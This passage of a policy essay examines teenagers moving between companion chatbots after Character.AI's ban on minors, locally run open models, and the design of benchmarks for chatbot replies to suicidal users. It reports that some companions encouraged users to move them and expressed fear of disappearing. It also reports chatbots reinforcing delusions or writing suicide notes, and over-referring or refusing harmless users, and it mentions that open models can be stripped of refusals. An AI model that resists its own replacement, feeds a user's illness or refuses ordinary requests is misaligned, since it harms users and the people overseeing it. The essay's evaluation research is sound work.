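The investigation is strong evidence that *b* can be large, but it provides little evidence about *m*. The site with the talkative emails had nearly 400 users. Another had 100,000, many of them from Character.AI communities, though some may have arrived before the ban. Character.AI had more than 20 million users, so even if all 100,000 came from there, they would be about half a percent of its users. Dozens of other small sites and several large uncensored ones were also available, so the combined figure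 could be much higher.

Commercial data are not enough to estimate how many users will move to less protected services. Character.AI had about 184 million website visits a month when the ban began, according to Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. A later fall from that baseline would not show where users went. Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reports that the number of minors had already dropped noticeably after earlier, milder safeguards. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts companion apps' mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier, but that growth may not have come from teenagers leaving Character.AI.

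Researchers could measure these movements better with web traffic data. EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out* (2026) reports where people go after leaving ChatGPT's website. Claude received 2.1% of that outbound traffic over six months and 3.2% over the most recent thirty days. The same analysis of a companion site, for the weeks before and after a ban, would give a rough estimate of how many users moved to other services. It could not easily separate minors from adults, and it would miss anyone who started running a model at home.

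Character.AI may soon provide another opportunity to measure where users go. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), says the platform will close if no acceptable buyer comes forward, which would displace all its remaining users at once. Forty state attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy court for privacy and safety protections. They could also ask the company to invite users to join an independent survey, so that researchers could find out three months later what those people were using instead.

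The best current account of individual reactions comes from Reddit comments that Harrison Dupré collected in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*. One self-described minor had tried to quit and failed, and was glad that the company was taking the chatbot away. Another described being severely depressed and spending 13 hours a day on it, and wrote that it "kinda keeps me alive". A 20-year-old planned to leave rather than upload an ID. A ban could plausibly help the first commenter, endanger the second and inconvenience the third, but nobody knows how many users resemble each of them.

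### People who take a companion with them

Even people who have spent a year with one companion may switch services, because some try to move the companion itself rather than start again with another. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people in close relationships with chatbots, surveyed 43 and analysed more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. They collected the data in late 2025, after OpenAI had replaced a model that many of these people loved and while users were complaining about new guardrails.

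The disruptions rarely ended users' relationships with their companions. Many participants copied their saved memories and instructions to another platform and tried to recreate the companion there. Of the six interviewees whose destinations the paper gives, five moved to rival mainstream assistants and one to a model running locally. Some said their companion had encouraged the move, and a few companions had expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. Users in that position may feel that they are rescuing the companion by leaving the old service.

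These findings probably exaggerate how determined most users are. The researchers recruited mostly through communities devoted to AI relationships, and people who had lost interest after the update would have had little reason to be there. Many participants were also reacting to a change in the model's personality rather than to a safeguard. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026), a study of 3,383 Reddit posts about AI romance, found that discussion shifted over the years from intimacy towards platforms' rules and technical problems. Users evidently notice what companies change, but complaining is much more common than leaving.

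### What age checks on pornography sites suggest

Age checks on pornography sites are a better-measured example. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by David Lang and colleagues, uses Google search data to study American states that had passed laws requiring such checks. To estimate what would have happened without the law, it uses a method called synthetic control, which compares each state with a combination of states without such a law, weighted to match its earlier search patterns.

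In the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site to comply, fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. The laws changed behaviour, partly by moving users to a site that ignored them.

The percentages have different baselines, so they cannot be subtracted from each other to show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to its rival. The data also measure searches rather than visits, and they do not distinguish minors from adults. Pornhub responded in most of these states by blocking all visitors, so the results mostly reflect a complete loss of access to the site. An age check that adults could pass might displace fewer of them.

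Britain's experience suggests that some of the reaction is temporary. After the country began requiring strict age checks for pornography in July 2025, daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to around 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom, the communications regulator. People also use VPNs for many purposes other than avoiding age checks.

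The pornography studies could overestimate or underestimate how many chatbot users would move to less protected services. One pornography site is a close substitute for another, whereas a companion chatbot has a history with its user, which should make people slower to switch. But attachment also gives them a stronger reason to keep looking for a replacement. Someone who leaves a chatbot may also go to a service with better safeguards, which has no obvious equivalent in the pornography studies.

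### Mainstream rivals and lightly moderated apps

A person who leaves one chatbot may well go to another mainstream assistant, because these are the ones most people know. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT and 24% Gemini, compared with 3% for Character.AI. Users who move from a companion app to a general-purpose assistant could even be better protected, since general-purpose assistants did much better than companion chatbots in the simulated adolescent emergencies mentioned earlier.

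This can change the result of the invented example. Suppose 150 of the 200 teenagers who move go to a mainstream assistant where the rate of serious harm is 7 in 1,000, and only 50 go to the service where it is 25 in 1,000. The restriction then adds a net 0.3 cases among the movers instead of 3, and prevents a net 4.5 cases overall instead of 1.8.

The argument that users will move to less protected services is therefore weaker against restrictions on companion apps than against strict rules for mainstream assistants. If New York's limits on emotional talk make every mainstream assistant dull for a 16-year-old, switching to another one won't get her a warmer conversation. The services that still offer one will mostly be those that ignore the law.

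State laws apply to many of those services. A developer in Paris who offers a companion chatbot to Californians is an operator, just as OpenAI is. But the laws are hard to enforce. A state official would first have to learn that the site with nearly 400 users existed. It earned about $100 a month, so a penalty of thousands of dollars might close it but would hardly compensate anyone. The developer built it in three weeks, so somebody could replace it just as fast. Pressure on app stores and payment companies would probably achieve more than pursuing sites one at a time, since even a one-person company needs a way to collect subscriptions.

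### Models that people run at home

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The law treats a company that runs such a model and offers it to the public like any other operator. Character.AI had begun adapting open-weight models to save money, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). This did not exempt it from California's rules.

The law barely applies to a model that someone runs on their own computer. It makes the operator responsible for crisis protocols, age checks and notices, including a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, but no company is operating the model. Treating the user as the operator wouldn't help, because he would owe these duties to himself. The developer that published the model can't see the conversation, so it can't detect a crisis or alert a parent, and it can't recall copies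 that people have already downloaded.

A legislature could instead regulate developers before they publish a model, for example by requiring them to train it to respond well to suicidal users. The audit by Nepal and colleagues found that models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers reliably gave a crisis line number, so many developers seem to do this already. But the largest open models need more memory than a home computer has, so people at home usually run smaller ones, which may respond less well. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) also cites research showing that people can modify open models so that they no longer refuse any request. A training requirement would therefore protect people who use the published version but do little for those who choose a version with the safety training removed.

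Running a model at home also has advantages for some people. No company reads the conversation or profits from prolonging it, and nobody can send the police because of it. A person who would otherwise hide suicidal thoughts might type them into such a model, but nobody else would know if the reply was bad.

Lee, Howison and colleagues studied why people choose these models by analysing discussions from 2023 to January 2025 in a large Reddit community. Members wanted privacy, reliability and cheap experimentation. Some also objected to the "paternalistic" filters of commercial chatbots, which one compared to a knife too dull to cut. Complicated installation, weaker performance and the price of hardware put people off. One member calculated that a new consumer computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to become cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

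Running a model on one's own computer has become easier since then. Installing a small model now takes no programming, and a recent laptop can run one, though more slowly and less capably than a commercial service. The best open models still need equipment that few households own. Most people who leave a mainstream chatbot today probably don't run their own model, but legislators should not assume this will still be true in five years.

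### How much friction is enough

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans were ineffective for social media and that lawmakers are now repeating the mistake with chatbots. She prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. Displacement is a good reason to prefer them, but a rule can be effective without stopping everyone. In the invented example, the restriction does some good even when a fifth of the teenagers move to a much worse service.

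Small obstacles stop a surprising number of people. The most important example comes from suicide prevention. Where authorities have made a common method of suicide harder to access, total suicides have often fallen because, although some people switched to another method as critics of such restrictions had expected, many did not. The analogy to chatbots is limited because a suicidal impulse can pass within hours, while loneliness lasts, and people can switch to another chatbot in a minute.

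A ban may also mostly remove users who were in little danger. Lee, Bo and colleagues point out that their participants' persistence contradicts earlier research, in which people tended to give up on a technology once it became harder to use. Both findings could be true. A teenager who chats with a cartoon character out of boredom will probably do something else if the app asks for an ID, while one who believes that the character keeps her alive will keep looking for a replacement. This difference is a reason to look at who moves as well as how many, and to be more careful when withdrawing a service than when refusing to offer one.

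A company that closes its chatbot to minors can influence what they do next. It can give them notice, let them save their stories and ask those who seem most attached whether anyone else knows how they are feeling. It can also warn them that the owner of a small companion site may be able to read everything they write, which many of them probably don't know.

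## Testing a safeguard for both kinds of error

When a company changes how its chatbot answers suicidal users, the new version may miss people in danger, or it may refer, interrupt or drive away people who only wanted to talk. Researchers now have fairly good tests for the first mistake, but few of those tests would catch the second.

### How a simulated conversation becomes a score

Testing a chatbot on hundreds of suicidal people would be unethical, so researchers simulate these users. One language model plays the user, the chatbot being tested replies, and another model, called the judge, scores the conversation using questions that clinicians helped write.

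*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 case descriptions of fictional people. In 160 of them, the person faces at least one of four dangers: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The other 40 face none. The descriptions are based partly on the accounts of people who had lived through such problems. GPT-4o plays each person for up to 20 turns and lets any danger emerge gradually. It also acts as the judge, rating the severity of each danger and answering a list of 47 questions, most of them about the chatbot's replies. A "yes" usually earns one point, "partly" half a point and "no" nothing. The judge skips questions that don't apply, and the points are converted into a score out of 100.

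The researchers tested 33 models in 125 configurations. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the questions about risk, 96.11. Nearly every model was supportive, and the average score for supportive conversation was 99.8. The models differed much more in how well they explored the danger, for example by asking how immediate it was, with scores from 22 to 93. A sympathetic tone is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot will find out what is wrong. Letting a model reason for longer before replying didn't help on average, and lowered the risk score in 21 of 30 comparisons.

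### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, six clinicians rated 151 of the conversations, with at least three rating each one. The judge agreed with their consensus on 94.2% of answers, while two clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues take this to mean that the judge applies the rules more consistently than clinicians do.

The comparison makes the judge look better than it is. A consensus smooths out individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably also match it more often than they match a colleague. The 94.2% also seems to include conversations that the researchers used to refine the judge's instructions. And if nearly every chatbot passes a question, a judge that always answered "pass" would be right almost every time. On the harder question of how severe a suicide risk was, the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time, and two clinicians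 matched each other 65.7% of the time.

Some benchmarks correct for agreement by chance, which makes their figures a better guide than a raw percentage. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) reports that most experts agreed with its judge in 83.3% of cases. This is 0.667 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a suicide risk benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health, reports a respectable chance-corrected figure of 0.77 between clinicians and at least as much between clinicians and the judge.

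The simulated users are harder to check. Vowels and colleagues compared theirs with 50 real conversations and found that the language was similar. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison can't show that the suicidal characters are realistic. Some researchers have used real chat logs instead. Tech Policy Press's *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes two papers on AI and delusion that analysed nearly 400,000 messages from the chats of only 19 people.

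### What other tests have found

SIM-VAIL, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tests whether chatbots go along with a user's illness. According to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health, SIM-VAIL's developers ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 simulated users with vulnerabilities such as depression and psychosis. They found that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns of thought. Vowels and colleagues point out that these conversations stop after ten turns, or earlier if the chatbot fails. The test therefore can't show whether a chatbot would have noticed its mistake and recovered.

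Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 variants of models released up to July 2026. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Most of the remaining failures came when a user presented something as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about their own suicide. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the evaluation showed helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appearing in the same reply. For example, a chatbot may urge someone to get support but still write the note, and a test that only checked for a hotline number would pass that reply.

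Most of these tests, including the audit by Nepal and colleagues, use a developer interface, so their results may not hold for the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had research assistants paste a simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website, then ran the same 14 scenarios through the developer interface. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the developer interface. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the difference was smaller. Both models are now old, and the scenarios concerned conspiracies and delusions. A more recent comparison by Transluce found that, apart from their crisis banners, apps were not generally safer than the developer interface.

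Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with results from that August. The August results came from an earlier benchmark by one of the team, which used the same developer interface and scenarios. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but the ratio had reversed by October. A company can evidently change a model without changing its name, so a good score may no longer apply a few months later.

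### What the scores leave out

Ten of the 100 characters in VERA-MH have no suicide risk and serve as a control group. But when the judge finds no risk in a conversation, it marks every category "not relevant" and stops. A chatbot would therefore lose no points if it gave nothing but a crisis line number to a man who had merely had a bad week.

K-Bench has a similar gap. If a character faces no danger, the judge skips the questions about recognising and exploring risk. An unneeded referral could still lower the score for "autonomy and boundaries", which covers whether guidance towards further support is proportionate. But the average score for that category is 99.4, so either chatbots rarely overreact or the questions almost never detect it when they do.

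Press coverage has the same slant. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. That is a serious fault, but the obvious remedy for a developer who reads only findings like this is to refer everybody. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations have focused on emergencies. The company worked with more than 80 licensed experts to build a benchmark that covers a wider range of conversations, including everyday stress and difficult relationships.

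None of VERA-MH's five scoring categories counts abandoned conversations either, although its simulations already produce them. Its early simulated users wrote flawless paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. To make them more realistic, Belli and colleagues told them to leave if they felt they would get nothing more of use, and many then left in apparent frustration. Counting these departures would add very little to the cost of a full evaluation, which is about $220 per chatbot. The count would be only a rough guide, because simulated frustration may not match a real person's.

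### Adding harmless twins

To measure unneeded interventions, researchers could pair each dangerous conversation with a harmless one that uses similar words. For example, a widower writes that he can't face another winter without his wife and has said his goodbyes. In the harmless version, a widower writes that he can't face another winter in that house without his wife and asks how to sell it. Researchers should do the same for Transluce's finding about creative writing. If a chatbot loses points for writing a suicidal character's farewell letter, the test should also include a novelist with an ordinary reason to ask for one. Otherwise a company can improve its score by having its chatbot refuse every novelist who asks for such a letter.

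Clinicians and people who have been suicidal should first read each pair without being told which twin is which. If they can't agree, the pair should go in a separate group, where the chatbot should reply with a question. The invented results below are for four chatbots, each tested on 100 people at risk and their 100 harmless twins.

| Chatbot | At-risk users referred | At-risk users it kept talking to | Harmless users referred | Harmless requests answered in full |
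|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers everyone and stops | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Never refers | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Answers everyone and adds a crisis line number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Asks first and refers if needed | 95 | 98 | 4 | 97 |

The first chatbot would get a perfect score on a test that measured only referrals for people at risk, but it is useless to the widower with a house to sell. The third gives as many unneeded referrals as the first but withholds no answers, so a test should count referrals and lost answers separately. Choosing between the third and the fourth means deciding whether 96 unneeded phone numbers are worse than five missed referrals. I expect most people would tolerate the phone numbers, but a single combined score would hide that choice.

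The twins are deliberately difficult, so the fourth chatbot would refer far fewer than 4% of ordinary users, most of whom never mention death. A company that wants the real rate needs clinicians to read a random sample of actual conversations.

### Why a good reply is not an outcome

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial later found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Scores for chatbot replies could mislead in the same way, because a reply that satisfies every clinician on the panel can still make a tired, ashamed person close the app.

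Vowels and colleagues accept that K-Bench measures whether a conversation follows their criteria, not whether anyone seeks help or feels better. A transcript can't establish either outcome, even in principle, because people can react differently to equally good replies, as they did in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

### Randomising the reply

The most direct way to measure outcomes is to assign users at random to different replies and contact them later. Both groups would get the crisis line number. If users declined it, the chatbot might ask those in one group what stood in the way. With those in the other group, it would keep listening and mention the number again later. Researchers could ask both groups a week later whether they had contacted anyone for help, and three months later whether they had attempted suicide.

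The number of participants needed depends mostly on how common the outcome is. The rates in this table are invented, and the last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Outcome | Usual reply | Better reply | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts a service within a week | 10% | 13% | about 1,800 |
| Attempts suicide within three months | 2% | 1.6% | about 17,000 |
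| Dies by suicide within a year | 0.1% | 0.08% | about 350,000 |

If only three in ten people answered the first survey, that study would need about 6,000 people in each group. By OpenAI's estimate, that many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent every couple of hours, although only some would agree to take part. Deaths are much harder to study. Researchers would need more participants and would have to match them to death records, so the company would need to know who its users were. Many people confide in a chatbot because it doesn't know who they are.

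Missing answers could also reverse the result. Suppose one reply is so irritating that the most desperate users leave and ignore the survey. Their group would then look healthier than it is, and the worse reply would seem better. Researchers should therefore use some channel other than the chatbot to contact everyone they assigned to a group, and report how many people in each group they failed to reach.

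Some experiments on suicidal people would be monstrous, such as withholding a crisis line number from a person with a plan to see what happens. But when clinicians don't know which of two decent replies is better, a company that picks one for everybody is also running an experiment, without learning which reply works better. OpenAI moved sensitive conversations to a more cautious model in September 2025. If it had first done this for a random half of adult users for a month, it might now know whether the change helped.

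Consent is the harder problem, because a person in crisis can't be expected to read a research consent form. The company could ask adults in advance, as it does with Trusted Contact, but people who agree may be more trusting than people who don't. An independent board would need the power to stop the trial, and clinicians would have to be available whenever a survey answer showed that someone was in danger.

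### Comparing states

Because state laws start on different dates, they allow a rough experiment. Researchers could compare how outcomes change in Washington after its law takes effect in January 2027 with how they change over the same months in states without such a law. Suppose (again with invented figures) that emergency visits for self-harm fell from 200 to 188 per 100,000 people in Washington and from 200 to 195 in the other states. The law's estimated effect would be 7 fewer visits per 100,000, assuming that Washington's rate would also have fallen by 5 without the law.

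Suicides are too rare to show whether a state's chatbot law is working. Belli and colleagues cite figures of more than 48,000 suicides and 2.2 million attempts in the United States in 2024. At that rate, a state of eight million people, about the size of Washington, has about 1,100 suicides a year, and chance alone typically changes the number by about 4% from one year to the next. If one in twenty of those people had confided in a chatbot, and the law saved a fifth of them, the total would fall by 1%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Attempts are about 45 times as common as deaths, so hospital visits for attempts are a better measure, although many people who attempt suicide never go to a hospital.

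A company may also apply one state's rules everywhere. The comparison would then find no difference between states even if the safeguard worked well. Researchers can check for this by running the same simulated users from accounts in several states to see whether the replies differ. If they don't, researchers could instead compare users just under and just over 18, since New York's new restrictions protect people under 18, though plenty else changes when people reach that age.

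### What California's annual reports will show

The annual reports that SB 243 requires from July 2027 will show the public how many crisis referrals operators make, which few companies have disclosed voluntarily. A sudden fall in one operator's count could raise questions about what had changed in its model. The reports will also describe operators' protocols, so researchers can group operators by their stated protocols and test whether their chatbots follow them.

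Like Oregon's count, California's can't show either kind of error. A chatbot that refers everyone and then stops would report a high total, which wouldn't reveal the conversations it had ended. The total also leaves out the people a chatbot missed. The law calls for evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't prescribe one, so two operators may count different things. One figure a year is too coarse to compare with hospital visits before and after a change.

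The reports would be far more useful with four more figures: how many different people received a referral, how many of them kept talking afterward, what share of a random sample of referrals clinicians judged unnecessary, and what share of a random sample of other conversations they judged to have needed one. An operator could publish all four without publishing users' words. Clinicians would have to read private conversations to produce the last two, so the operator should remove names first and sample only from users who have agreed. The samples of other conversations would also have to be large, because nearly all of those conversations on a general-purpose assistant will be unrelated to mental health.
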